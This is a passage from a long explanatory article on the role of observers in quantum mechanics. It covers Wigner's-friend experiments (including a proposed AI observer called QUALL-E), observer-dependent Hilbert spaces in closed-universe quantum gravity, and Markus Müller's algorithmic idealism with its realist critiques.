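|---|---|---|
| Reflex agent | Set a switch to match it | 80.8% |
| Guessing agent | Used it to guess a second result | 80.4% |
| Fixed-stake agent | Recorded it, but always bet the same amount | 79.7% |
| Betting agent | Used it to decide how much to bet on a second result | 78.8% |

All four beat the 75% limit by a clear margin. The scores fall as the programs get more complicated, mainly because errors have more chances to occur in longer programs.

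If an observer is a system that records information and acts on it, the experiment gives some reason to doubt Local Friendliness. But each program had only a few qubits, and the experimenters had worked out the betting rule in advance. The same chip held Alice's and Bob's qubits and generated their "free" choices, so the experiment does not rule out a hidden influence between them.

### An artificial intelligence as the friend

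In *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2023) proposed an experiment with a more convincing friend called QUALL-E, a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. A quantum computer can run its programs backwards, so Alice could in principle reverse QUALL-E's thoughts, which she could never do with a human's.

They also proved a new theorem that includes assumptions about thoughts. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) lists these assumptions. One is that my own communicable thoughts are absolutely real. Another, called Friendliness, is that if somebody else shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, they have thoughts too, and the thoughts they communicate are as real as mine. A solipsist rejects Friendliness, so the experiment would create no conflict for her, but she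 would have to deny that anyone other than herself, including QUALL-E, had ever observed anything.

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, objects that the reasons for these assumptions concern consciousness, whereas the theorem defines thoughtfulness as human-level cognitive ability. Someone who doubts that a very capable program is conscious could accept the experiment's result and deny that QUALL-E ever had an experience for Alice to erase. Kent also argues that the proof needs a stronger assumption, because the number of thinking agents might change between phases of the experiment.

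The experiment is a long way off. Artificial intelligence has advanced quickly since 2022, but Laux and Cavalcanti note that quantum computers lag far behind what the experiment would need. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, estimates that the two sides would have to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel that far, and Alice would have to reverse QUALL-E's thought and measure the particle before any signal about Bob's choice could reach her. According to the study, the technology is nevertheless feasible within decades.

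### Ways out of the theorem

If quantum mechanics applies to Charlie, one of the assumptions has to go. The main interpretations differ over which:

| Interpretation | What it gives up | What happened to Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | Quantum mechanics for observers | He saw one result, and Alice cannot reverse it |
| Many worlds | Absoluteness | One Charlie saw "up" and another saw "down" |
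| Hidden variables | Locality | He saw one result, but choices can have distant effects |
| QBism | Absoluteness | He had an experience that is a result for him |
| Relational quantum mechanics | Absoluteness | He saw one result relative to himself |

Chalmers and McQueen's theory belongs in the first row. If consciousness causes collapse quickly enough, Alice and Bob could never exceed the limit with a conscious friend, though they could with a photon in the friend's place. If QUALL-E were conscious, an experiment with it might therefore distinguish their theory from the others.

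Neither the many-worlds interpretation nor Bohmian mechanics, the best-known hidden-variable theory, gives minds a special role. In many-worlds, the wave function never collapses and the Schrödinger equation always applies. Charlie becomes two people with different memories, and Alice brings both branches back together when she reverses the laboratory. Critics usually object that it is hard to say what probability means if every result happens. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and a wave that spans all of them guides their motion. Charlie sees one result, but what Alice does can affect Bob's particle instantly.

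Another option is to give up free choice. Alice's and Bob's choices might be correlated with Charlie's result because of a common cause, or might affect it backwards in time. Bong and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced a theory of this kind that makes all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

QBism, which Christopher Fuchs, Rüdiger Schack and David Mermin developed, starts from an agent's experience. A quantum state summarizes what an agent expects to experience, and collapse is just the agent updating those expectations. Wigner and his friend can use different states because they have different information and make different bets. QBists do not claim that the world consists of experiences, though their view can sound like idealism. According to Zwirn, measurement is an agent's action on the external world, and quantum mechanics does not directly describe that world.

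Zwirn's own interpretation, convivial solipsism, is closer to the views in earlier sections. On this view, there is no collapse, and in a measurement an observer's perception selects one part of a superposition. Other observers exist, but no observer has access to another's perceptions, and two people who measure the same thing may get different results. They can never discover a disagreement, because when I ask you what you saw, your answer is another of my perceptions, and it always fits the earlier ones. The view is consistent, but it gives up the shared world that makes most people believe in other observers.

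Mukherjee and Hance (2025) raise a more modest objection to the theorem in *Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios*. They point out that when Alice reverses Charlie's measurement, no trace of his result is left anywhere. They call such results "pseudo events" and argue that we cannot treat them like results that last. The distinction is reasonable, but using it to defend absolute events means saying that whether Charlie saw a result depends on whether Alice later erases it, which is hard to accept if Charlie is a person.

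### Perspectives without minds

In relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in the 1990s, a fact about one physical system holds only relative to another that has interacted with it. Similarly, a passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and neither description is truer than the other. The particle's spin is up relative to Charlie, who has interacted with it, but has no definite value relative to Alice, who has not yet done so.

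In relational quantum mechanics, any physical system can be an observer. Covoni and Rovelli (2025) write in *Tractatus Quanticus* that "perspectives are not about minds", and compare them to the reference frames that physicists use to describe motion. A stone has a perspective in this sense, just as it has a speed relative to the ground. They add that a person's knowledge "does not create the world", because that knowledge is a physical part of the world it describes. So although the theory makes every fact depend on an "observer", it isn't a form of idealism.

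The philosopher Emily Adlam has argued that relative facts could destroy the evidence for quantum mechanics. Suppose Alice measures a particle, writes "up" in her notebook and tells Bob. If all facts are relative, what Bob hears is a fact relative to Bob, and nothing guarantees that it matches what Alice saw. Alice has the same problem when she reads her notebook the next day, because she interacts with it again and what she reads is a new fact, relative to her at that time. Unless something ties it to what she saw the day before, she cannot know her own results. But physicists believe in quantum mechanics because of results that they recorded and compared, so the interpretation would undermine the evidence it depends on.

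Di Biagio and de la Hamette (2026), in *Adlam's Frame*, mention the reply that people can still establish the truth by interacting with each other and with the world, just as two trains can be at rest relative to each other although nothing is absolutely at rest. If Bob hears Alice say "up" and then measures the particle in the same way, he will get "up" too. But what he hears and what he measures are both facts relative to Bob, and Adlam's worry was whether they match what Alice saw.

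In 2023, Adlam and Rovelli suggested a stronger remedy, adding a rule that if Bob measures the part of Alice that stores her result, he finds the result she saw. *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* (Adlam, 2025) argues that Alice's result can then be an absolute fact, and only the way things behave is relative. The particle may respond differently to Alice and to Bob because it is entangled with them in different ways. This preserves the evidence, but if Charlie's result is also absolute, the Local Friendliness theorem applies, and the revised theory has to give up locality or free choice.

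None of this explains how Alice remains the same observer from one day to the next. Terris (2026) argues in *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* that to observe something scientifically, an observer must interact with it, record the result, keep the record and be able to relate it to later ones. A single qubit can interact with a particle, but it can't compare two results without extra memory. A computer could meet all of these conditions, so this stricter definition doesn't require consciousness either.

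### What physicists think

In 2025 the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers about quantum mechanics. According to The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means* (2025), the Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular, with 36%. Gizmodo reports 17% for information-based approaches (including QBism), 15% for many worlds and 7% for Bohmian mechanics.

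Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* adds that almost half of the experimental physicists favoured Copenhagen, compared with 33% of the theorists. Brukner attributed Copenhagen's popularity to its usefulness in everyday work. More than half of the people who chose it were not very confident in their answer. The survey shows no consensus on what a measurement is. Someone can hold the Copenhagen interpretation and think that a Geiger counter completes a measurement, so the 36% who favoured Copenhagen should not be counted as supporting Wigner.

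### Uranium before there was life

The decay of a uranium atom is a quantum event. According to the Schrödinger equation, each uranium atom in a newly formed zircon crystal soon enters a superposition of having decayed and not having decayed. If the crystal formed 4.4 billion years ago, no animal was there to observe it. The interpretations give different accounts of what happened to such an atom:

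| Interpretation | Had the atom decayed before there was life? |
|---|---|
| Conscious collapse | Neither yes nor no, if nothing was conscious |
| Other collapse theories | Yes or no, because of a random physical process |
| Many worlds | Yes in some branches and no in others |
| Bohmian mechanics | Yes or no, depending on where its particles started |
| Relational quantum mechanics | Yes or no, relative to the rest of the crystal |
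| QBism | The theory only guides what a geologist should expect to find |

The Copenhagen interpretation is missing because its answer depends on whether a crystal counts as a measuring device.

In relational quantum mechanics, the outcome of a measurement is relative to an observer, as speed is, and the observer can be a piece of rock. In the many-worlds interpretation, the outcome depends on the branch. QBism makes the quantum state depend on an agent but leaves open what an unobserved crystal is doing. Only in conscious-collapse theories is the outcome unsettled until a mind observes it, and so far no experiment supports them.

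Even the view that consciousness causes collapse is not a form of idealism. On this view, uranium would have existed before minds did, and the Schrödinger equation would have determined the amplitudes for each atom to have decayed. The first conscious creature's mind would have turned these possibilities into a single result, but it would not have created the uranium.

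## Observers inside a closed universe

In an ordinary quantum experiment, the observer is outside the system being measured. No observer can be outside the universe, which makes it hard to apply quantum mechanics to the universe as a whole. Several calculations imply that a closed universe has only one possible state, and that the theory describes a varied world only when an observer is added to it.

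The problem concerns closed universes, which are finite but have no outer boundary. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional example, since someone who flies due east never reaches an edge and eventually returns to where they started. Our universe could be closed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cosmic Paradox Reveals the Awful Consequence of an Observer-Free Universe* (2025).

A system's Hilbert space is the space of its possible quantum states, and its dimension is the largest number of states that a perfect measurement could tell apart. The dimension is two for a single bit, four for two bits and infinite for a hydrogen atom. A system whose Hilbert space has one dimension can't store even the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the universe were like that, a universe in which you had breakfast this morning would be no different from one in which you skipped it. *Observers and Timekeepers*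 (2025) points out that a system with only one state also cannot change over time, so nothing could happen in such a universe.

### Why the calculations give one state

In 2019 the physicist Juan Maldacena applied a formula developed for black holes to a closed universe and found that such a universe had only one state. His colleague Ying Zhao told Quanta Magazine that she was "pretty shocked by that argument" and tried to argue with him.

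The simplest argument for the result uses the holographic principle, under which the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can hold. A closed universe has no boundary, so the limit is zero. Harlow (2026), in *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state*, calls this the least precise of the arguments.

Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025) give more exact arguments in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*. Suppose that universes A and B differ only in that a lamp is on in A and off in B. If we prepared A and then tested for B, the probability of finding B should be 0. To calculate this probability, physicists add up contributions from all the spacetimes that could connect the two states, a method called the gravitational path integral. Because the probability is a square, the sum involves two copies of the problem, one leading from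 A to B and the other from B to A.

Spacetimes that stay within each copy contribute 0, because a lamp that is on doesn't match one that is off. But the rules also allow spacetimes that cross between the copies and connect A to A and B to B. The lamps then match, so these spacetimes contribute 1. The total is about 1 instead of 0, as if A and B were the same universe, however much they differ.

The path integral gives only averages, so Harlow and colleagues also describe an argument that doesn't use it. Some closed universes appear to have an exact counterpart in a theory without gravity. In that theory, the overlap between A and B, which we square to get the probability, is the product of a number that depends only on A and a number that depends only on B. This can hold for all states only if they are multiples of a single state, like arrows along one straight line.

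### How the number of states grows

Harlow and colleagues propose that an observer inside a closed universe can describe its experience with ordinary quantum mechanics, using a Hilbert space of about e^S dimensions, where S measures the observer's degrees of freedom. The description is approximate, but its errors are exponentially small in S.

They assume three things about an observer. It has about e^S internal states, which limits how precisely it can measure anything. It is classical, meaning its records stay the same when its surroundings interact with it. And it is entangled with those surroundings, so its records are correlated with them. They then change the rules of the calculation by copying the observer's record and treating the copy as outside the universe, where gravity does not affect it.

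Suppose the record has n bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A spacetime that crosses between the two copies of the problem now has to connect the observer in one copy to the observer in the other, and it contributes only if their records match. Two random strings of n bits match with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of mistaking a lit lamp for an unlit one falls from about 1 to about 1/2ⁿ.

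We can also estimate the number of dimensions from this probability. If two arrows point in random directions in a plane, the square of their overlap is 1/2 on average. In three dimensions it is 1/3, and in D dimensions it is 1/D. An average of 1/2ⁿ therefore suggests that the space has 2ⁿ dimensions. This number equals e^S if S = n × ln 2, or about 0.69n.

| Observer's record | Dimensions | Probability of mistaking A for B |
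|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 1/2 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | About 0.001 |
| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ | About 10⁻³⁰ |
| A human being (S ≈ 10²⁴) | About e^(10²⁴) | About e^(−10²⁴) |

The first few rows only illustrate the pattern, because the proposal is meant for large observers. For a human being, the error has more than 10²³ zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Harlow and colleagues see no reason for a theory to be more exact than any observer could check. An observer can't keep growing to test the theory more closely, because its gravity would eventually make the universe collapse.

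### A camera, a particle or a crystal

None of the three assumptions refers to consciousness. A dashboard camera has a great many internal states, and its recordings are stable and correlated with the road, so it seems to qualify as an observer even if nobody watches the recordings.

Other physicists use observers that are even less like people. In *Baby Universes Nucleate by Hiding Observers from the Boundary* (Aguilar-Gutierrez and Mori, 2026), the observer is a heavy particle. In one example, it consists of 16 components chosen from 427, which gives about 4 × 10²⁸ possible arrangements. The particle starts in a wormhole between two quantum systems, and at low temperatures it can end up in a small closed universe of its own. The information about the particle's arrangement is then in the closed universe and no longer in the two systems.

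Geng (2026), in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers*, argues that the "observer" in several of these models is a physical field that arises from entanglement. Like rods and clocks, this field lets us say where and when other things happen. Uneven features of our universe, such as the distribution of galaxies, can do this too.

The zircon crystal that formed before there was life also seems to meet the three assumptions. It has an enormous number of internal states, and its lead atoms are a stable record of uranium decay. If the proposal is right, a closed universe may need something that keeps records, but a crystal could have done so before there were animals.

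### Competing rules

At about the same time, Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2025) proposed a different rule in *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view*. They leave out every spacetime that connects the observer in one copy of the problem to the observer in the other. They argue that a theory of what an observer experiences should include only histories in which that observer exists throughout.

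Akers, Bueller and colleagues (2025), in *On observers in holographic maps*, compared the two rules in a simplified model of gravity with one dimension of space and one of time. Let d be the observer's number of internal states, and let G be a number set by the strength of gravity in the model. The number of dimensions is then roughly:

- the smaller of d and G, under the rule of Harlow and colleagues
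- d × G, under the rule of Abdalla and colleagues

If d is 1,024 and G is a million, the first rule gives 1,024 dimensions and the second gives about a billion. The rules also differ in what the observer contributes. If the observer has only one internal state, the universe around it has one state under the first rule and about a million under the second. Abdalla and colleagues note, however, that an observer's own entropy limits how much it can learn about those states.

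Akers and colleagues explain the extra states by treating the surface where the observer meets its surroundings as a boundary. This gives the universe an inner edge to hold information, although it has no outer one. *Observers seeing gravitational Hilbert spaces* (2025) similarly finds the larger space of states no more surprising than that of a universe with an ordinary boundary.

Physicists have not settled which rule is right. Bozanic, Higginbotham and Waddell (2026), in *Subregion observer rules from generalized entanglement wedges*, see no reason from first principles to prefer either. They suggest neither may be sensible, or each may be the answer to a different question. Harlow objects that the rule of Abdalla and colleagues sometimes discards the largest contributions to the sum, but he calls both proposals "still rather speculative".

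Some physicists think no special rule is necessary. Zhao, who helped devise the first rule, argues in *It from Bit* (2026) that it isn't needed in de Sitter space, an expanding universe without matter. In a toy model, Zhao derives a Hilbert space with many dimensions for observers inside such a universe, even though the universe as a whole has only one state. Zhao says the weakest point is that the path integral may not be well defined in a universe with more dimensions than the toy model. In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) instead recover ordinary predictions by accounting for what observers have already seen and how little of the universe they can reach.

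### Doubts about the one-state result

Observers might not be needed if the original result is wrong. Harlow lists three possibilities: we do not live in a closed universe, the arguments contain a mistake, or the universe has one state and our experience is somehow consistent with that. The first would be surprising because we could learn something about the shape of the whole universe just by noticing that a lamp can be on or off.

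*Towards a holographic description of closed universes* (Liu, 2025) defends the second possibility and finds a weakness in each of the main arguments. The formula Maldacena used can fail when there is little entanglement, and Liu gives an example. The path-integral argument works in toy models, but nobody knows the full rules for adding up spacetimes in a realistic universe. The argument from a counterpart theory without gravity assumes too simple a relation between the two theories.

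Liu also describes some closed universes without adding observers, and concludes that a large closed universe should have many states. The conclusion depends on an unproved assumption about how the counterpart theory behaves, so it is a serious alternative to the one-state result but does not refute it.

The result also depends on technical choices. *Observers and Timekeepers* finds that it comes from adding up spacetimes of every shape with a particular balance between them, and that a different balance gives more states. *Boundary conditions and Hilbert spaces in no-roll quantum cosmology* (2026) studies a very simple closed universe that can expand or contract. Its space of states has one or two dimensions, depending on how the overlap between states is defined.

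### A world relative to one of its parts

If Harlow and colleagues are right, a closed universe has many states only relative to an observer, and the observer is part of that universe. This sounds circular, like the claim that the brain produces a world that includes the brain. If the whole universe has one state, it is hard to see where the observer's own 1,024 states come from.

Harlow and colleagues avoid the circularity by using two descriptions. The approximate description, the kind physicists use every day, already contains the observer and the lamp, each with many possible states. The fundamental description has only one state, and a mathematical rule translates the approximate description into it. Without special treatment for the observer, the translation loses the difference between a lamp that is on and one that is off. The observer's record preserves this difference but does not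 create the lamp.

The two descriptions need not contradict each other, because they can address different questions. *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025) interprets having one state to mean that an outsider could not tell closed universes apart, whatever they contain.

A more serious difficulty is that a closed universe has no outside. Harlow and colleagues take the one-state result to mean that there can be no external observer, yet their rule copies the observer's record into an external system. They reply that, from the observer's point of view, the copy is just another part of the surroundings. This shows that the copy does no harm, but not why the theory should include it. Until somebody derives the rule from something more fundamental, the proposal does poorly on the second test of coherence, because it relies on an external system to describe a closed universe.

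In *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity*, McBride (2026) agrees that physicists have partly assumed the observer rules rather than derived them, and recommends accepting that the descriptions with and without an observer are incompatible. But we normally expect a fundamental theory to explain why the approximate one works, and accepting both descriptions would leave this unexplained.

Harlow and colleagues require different observers to agree closely, so a world that exists relative to an observer need not be private. If I treat you as part of the matter I am studying, my results should match yours, apart from errors that are exponentially small in *your* S. For two human beings, the disagreement would be far too small to notice. By contrast, Adlam and Rovelli had to add a rule to relational quantum mechanics to guarantee that observers agree.

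Errors this small would not undermine the experiments that led physicists to quantum mechanics, so the proposal can pass the third test. But Harlow found another threat to the evidence. In some versions of the theory, the universe is most likely to get from one state to another by vanishing and being replaced by a new one that appears by chance. What an observer sees would then have almost nothing to do with how the universe began, and a physicist's notebook could describe experiments that never took place. Harlow suggests that we should perhaps discard such states because they don't fit what we observe. That is reasonable for someone who trusts their records, but it could not reassure someone who wondered whether those records had appeared by chance.

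## Algorithmic idealism, a theory built from first-person states

Algorithmic idealism, a theory by the physicist Markus Müller, is probably the most precise current attempt to derive a physical world from observers. It starts with their momentary states and gives a mathematical rule for how one state follows another. Müller thinks a physicist who wonders whether her records appeared by chance should ask what she will experience next, rather than the usual question of what kind of world she is in.

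*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) introduces the theory with a story set in 2048. You are dying and have paid a company to scan you, which will destroy your body, and then simulate you on a computer. You ask your doctor whether you will really wake up in the simulation. He laughs because he thinks you already know all the facts: there is a human being now, and there will be a computer running a simulation later.

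Müller thinks your question has an answer that the doctor's facts don't include. Nobody could discover it by scanning a thousand patients and questioning their simulations, because every simulated patient would remember falling asleep in hospital and claim to have woken up. He sees a similar gap in the Wigner's friend experiments, where there may be no single set of facts covering what everyone observes.

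### Patterns without a place

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, state the theory in two postulates:

- At any moment, you are one of an infinite collection of patterns. This pattern, your self state, settles everything there is to say about you, including your past and future.
- You move from your present self state, x, to a different one, y. Which one comes next is a matter of chance, and the chance is what a universal method of induction would give for y.

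Your self state contains your present experiences and your memories, including unconscious ones. It contains the craters on the far side of the Moon only if you have seen photographs of them. In Müller's view you are an "unembedded pattern", which exists as the number seven does and has no location. There is no physical time at this level either, so "next" refers only to the order of the states. Many philosophers would agree that a person is a pattern of experiences and memories, but they would say that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place.

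Realists explain why one state follows another by what happens in the brain. Müller cannot, so he needs a law that acts on self states directly, and he uses induction, which predicts the future from regularities in the past. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. Its chance of falling next is high even if it is too stupid to expect anything. The chances in the second postulate are therefore what an ideal reasoner would predict from a complete description of the insect's state, rather than anyone's beliefs.

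### Programs written by coin tosses

Müller has worked out one simplified version of the theory, which he calls the bit model. A self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and at each step it gains one bit. Someone in state 011 will be in state 0110 or 0111 next.

To find the chance of each, imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. It is universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer of this kind. Now write its program by tossing a coin for every bit. The chance that the output begins with x is:

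M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that make the computer print x

Coin tosses produce any particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts, and each extra bit halves the chance. Strings with short programs are therefore far more probable than strings without them. The program lengths in this table are only illustrative:

| A string of a million bits | Shortest program | Chance of tossing that program |
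|---|---|---|
| All ones | 100 bits | 2^(−100) |
| The binary digits of π | 500 bits | 2^(−500) |
| The results of a million coin tosses | About a million bits | About 2^(−1,000,000) |

The results of the coin tosses need a long program because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them.

The computer may also print x and then nothing more, so Müller rescales M to get a probability P for which the chances of the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to one. The chance that bit b comes next is then:

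P(b|x) = P(xb) ÷ P(x)

Suppose x consists of 1,000 ones. A short program can print ones forever. To print 1,000 ones and then a zero, a program must also specify when to switch, and writing the number 1,000 takes about 10 bits. A zero is therefore roughly 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times less probable than another one. After n ones, the chance of a zero is usually of the order of 1/n, so the longer a regularity has lasted, the more likely it is to continue.

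This resembles the approach Yudkowsky favoured for the vanishing spaceship, in which each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its starting probability. Yudkowsky used it to decide what to believe, whereas Müller makes it the law that determines what happens. Müller uses a computer only to define P and does not claim that the universe is one.

Different universal computers give different values of P, but the values for any string differ by no more than a constant factor, however long the string is. Müller counts as predictions only what all the computers agree on. He compares this to the change from Newton's mechanics, which predicts outcomes, to quantum mechanics, which predicts only probabilities. The bit model predicts only what infinitely many sets of probabilities have in common. This is consistent, but the theory gives you no number for your chance of waking up in the simulation,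 because a suitable choice of computer can make the chance of a single next bit almost anything. No program can calculate P exactly, either.

### How a world appears

Suppose that W is a world that a computer could simulate, chance events included, and that a rule picks out one growing string of bits in it, such as the record in your brain. W then gives its own probability for the next bit, which we can write as μ(b|x). Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates these statistics. Müller proved the following:

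With probability at least 2^(−K), the difference between P(b|x) and μ(b|x) shrinks to zero as x grows.

If this happens, your experiences will eventually unfold as if you lived in W, although only a series of self states exists at the basic level. The lower bound on the probability is higher for simpler worlds. It is about one in a million if K is 20 and about one in a trillion if K is 40.

The proof has two steps. First, the coin tosses have a 2^(−K) chance of beginning with the shortest program for W's statistics, in which case the output will follow those statistics. Second, the proof uses a known theorem about Solomonoff induction, the method of making predictions with algorithmic probability. If a computable process produces a series of bits, the method's predictions will almost certainly approach the true probabilities, even if the process is unknown to the predictor.

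The theorem guarantees only a tiny probability. If K is 1,000, which would be very short for a description of our world and your place in it, that probability is about 10^(−301). There are many possible worlds, so one of them might be likely to appear even if each is improbable, but Müller says he does not know whether the probability of settling into *some* computable law is one. He suggests that an observer who lost most of their memory could start again and would eventually succeed, but in the bit model observers never lose any memory. Müller has therefore proved that a lawful world can appear, and that simple ones have an advantage, but not that one probably will appear.

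A simple world can still be unpredictable. A program that tosses a fair coin forever is very short, but nobody can predict the results. According to Müller, we should expect simple laws that leave a great deal to chance, which is what quantum mechanics seems to describe.

He also thinks the theory explains why the universe had a simple beginning. A short program starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated as it runs, so an observer who works backwards will arrive at something like the Big Bang. This fits what cosmologists have found, but their findings came before the theory, and the theory would also fit many other histories with simple beginnings.

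This account allows for a zircon crystal older than life. The program for W can run for a long time, during which the crystal forms, before it produces the first bit of anyone's self state. But Müller calls such computations "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions". The crystal is as old as geologists say within the world that best predicts our experiences, but that world is not fundamental.

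### When two people share a world

Suppose you see a friend looking at a fire. The laws of your world give a probability for what your friend's brain will record next, which Müller calls the third-person probability. The second postulate gives a probability for what will happen to your friend's self state, which Müller calls the first-person probability. For a realist these are obviously the same. In Müller's theory they might differ. You might be almost certain to see your friend find ash in the grate, while your friend is almost certain to experience something else.

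He proved that the difference between the two probabilities almost certainly shrinks to zero if your friend's record in your world grows forever and never loses a bit. This again follows from Solomonoff induction. Your world is computable, so your friend's record comes from a computable process, and algorithmic probability gradually comes to match the probabilities of that process.

No friend lives for ever or remembers everything, so it matters how soon the probabilities come close. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program for your friend's self state x. Müller argues that the probabilities should agree when K(x) is much larger than the length of a program for your friend's behaviour in your world. That program has to contain the laws of your world and your friend's place in it. When K(x) is this large, your friend's memories are rich enough for an ideal reasoner to work out what kind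 of world they came from. Müller thinks ordinary people satisfy this condition.

When the two probabilities disagree, Müller calls the other observer a "probabilistic zombie". *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026), a later version of the 2025 paper, changes the name to "probabilistic changeling", after the children whom demons were said to swap for human ones. It gives the example of Charlie, who lives in a simulated world on your desk. If you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, you will see Charlie react with astonishment. But you have not altered Charlie's self state, and nothing in it points to a rabbit, so Charlie will probably go on experiencing a world without one. Unlike a zombie, the astonished person on your screen may be just as conscious as Charlie was. She remembers Charlie's life as her own, but she is a very unlikely continuation of it.

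The theory has a similar result for death. Müller imagines a meteorite that has a 99% chance of killing your friend. In your world, your friend will probably die. But the second postulate always provides a next self state, so something else must happen from your friend's first-person point of view. Müller cannot say what without a version of the theory that allows for forgetting, which he has not yet found.

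The theory also has consequences for ethics. Müller argues that running a computer simulation of a suffering person does no harm if nobody outside interferes, because the self states and the chances of suffering exist mathematically whether or not anybody runs the program. Intervening can do harm, because our choices then become part of the process that best predicts what the person will experience. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the theory, since it implies that running a sealed-off simulation of someone's torment is no worse than playing a film of it.

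### Brains that form by chance

If a universe lasts forever and its particles keep moving at random, they will sometimes form a copy of your brain, with memories of a life that never happened. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Most would fall apart almost at once, but in some models of the universe they vastly outnumber the brains that evolved on planets. In those models, if you ought to consider yourself equally likely to be any brain with your exact experiences, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

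The physicist Sean Carroll points out that this conclusion undermines itself, a problem that McQueen and Müller discuss under his name for it, "cognitive instability":

- Your evidence supports a certain model of the universe.
- According to the model, nearly all brains with your memories are Boltzmann brains.
- So you are probably a Boltzmann brain.
- A Boltzmann brain's memories of experiments and textbooks are false.
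- So you have no good evidence for the model.

The model fails the third test of coherence but could still be true. Some cosmologists go further and reject any model with too many Boltzmann brains.

Müller rejects the step from counting brains to probabilities. Suppose one ordinary brain and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains are in your self state. He thinks you are the pattern that all these brains represent, so it is a mistake to ask which of them you are, just as it would be to ask whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or your right. You can still sensibly ask whether your next experience will be of ordinary life or of sudden chaos, and the answer depends on P, not on the number of brains.

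To show that ordinary life is more probable, Müller considers how a program could pick out a Boltzmann brain with your memories. It could choose a fluctuation at random, but the chance of it containing exactly your memories is minuscule. Or it could search for a fluctuation that contained them, but it would then need a full description of your memories, which would make it very long. A program that simulates a planet with simple laws and follows one person on it has a much better chance of producing memories like yours.

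The number of Boltzmann brains hardly matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that your memories fill a million bits, and that a program that uses the regularities of life on a planet needs only 600,000 bits to produce them. The planet is then favored over a Boltzmann brain by a factor of about 2^400,000. Counting each of the 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains separately would reduce that factor by only about 2²⁹⁹.

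This would remove the instability, because a physicist could accept a model full of Boltzmann brains and still expect tomorrow to be normal. Part of the argument relies on Müller's condition for when an observer is a probabilistic zombie, which he supports but does not prove. A deeper limitation is that the bit model assumes memory is accurate. State 0110 can only have come from 011, so everyone's earlier states really occurred. Müller's second postulate also assumes that the future will tend to resemble the past. Someone who doubts her memory or her inductive reasoning therefore cannot use the theory to reassure herself without circular reasoning.

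### What the probabilities are probabilities of

Kelvin McQueen, who developed the theory of conscious collapse with Chalmers, is a realist. He and Müller wrote their 2026 paper as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. They agreed to count it as a success only if McQueen had to accept that Müller had a new and convincing answer, or Müller had to accept that his own theory needed more work.

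McQueen's main objection concerns the word "you" in the second postulate. If you have a 70% chance of being in state y next, there must be something that has this chance, and he argues that Müller has no good account of what it is.

McQueen uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test the idea that selves exist in addition to self states and move from one to another, as a soul might move between bodies. Surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, each remembering the patient's life. Müller's theory gives the patient about a 50% chance of becoming each of them. But if selves moved this way, the patient's self could go to only one body, leaving the other without a self, and no one could ever tell which body that was. There would also be a definite number of selves, while Müller's answer to the Boltzmann brain problem depends on there being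 no such number.

Perhaps, then, a self is only a series of connected states, as Parfit thought. McQueen replies that in Parfit's theory the connections come partly from the physical world. My state this morning and my state now belong together because one body links them in space and time. Unembedded patterns have no bodies to link them, and their contents do not connect them either, because there is a self state in which you read the next sentence, another in which you reread this one, and another in which you throw the page away. Defining a self as what follows the most probable path would mean that nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone, and the divided patient would have no most probable path.

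Müller replied that people use quantum mechanics successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. He also denied that his theory needs selves. In his thought experiment, a machine duplicates a woman called Alice, and her two copies see different things. The machine then duplicates each copy, and so on, until after 10 rounds 1,024 people remember being Alice. Müller regards them all as equally real, and if their self states are conscious ones, they are all conscious. He doesn't suppose that a soul enters one of them and leaves the rest without consciousness. Before the experiment, Alice can still ask what she should expect, and P assigns a probability to each outcome.

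This avoids the empty bodies, but it does not answer McQueen's question. Suppose one copy sees a red door and the other a green one in every round. After ten rounds, one of the 1,024 people will have seen only red doors. Because that history is so regular, Müller's rule might give Alice much more than a 1 in 1,024 chance of experiencing it. But all 1,024 people exist, and nothing about them makes that person a more likely future for Alice than the rest. The comparison with quantum mechanics does not help much either. Physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment and counting the results, but counting people here would give 1 in 1,024 every time. Müller agrees that, without such checks, he has to explain more clearly what his probabilities mean.

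### Traces of a chaotic environment

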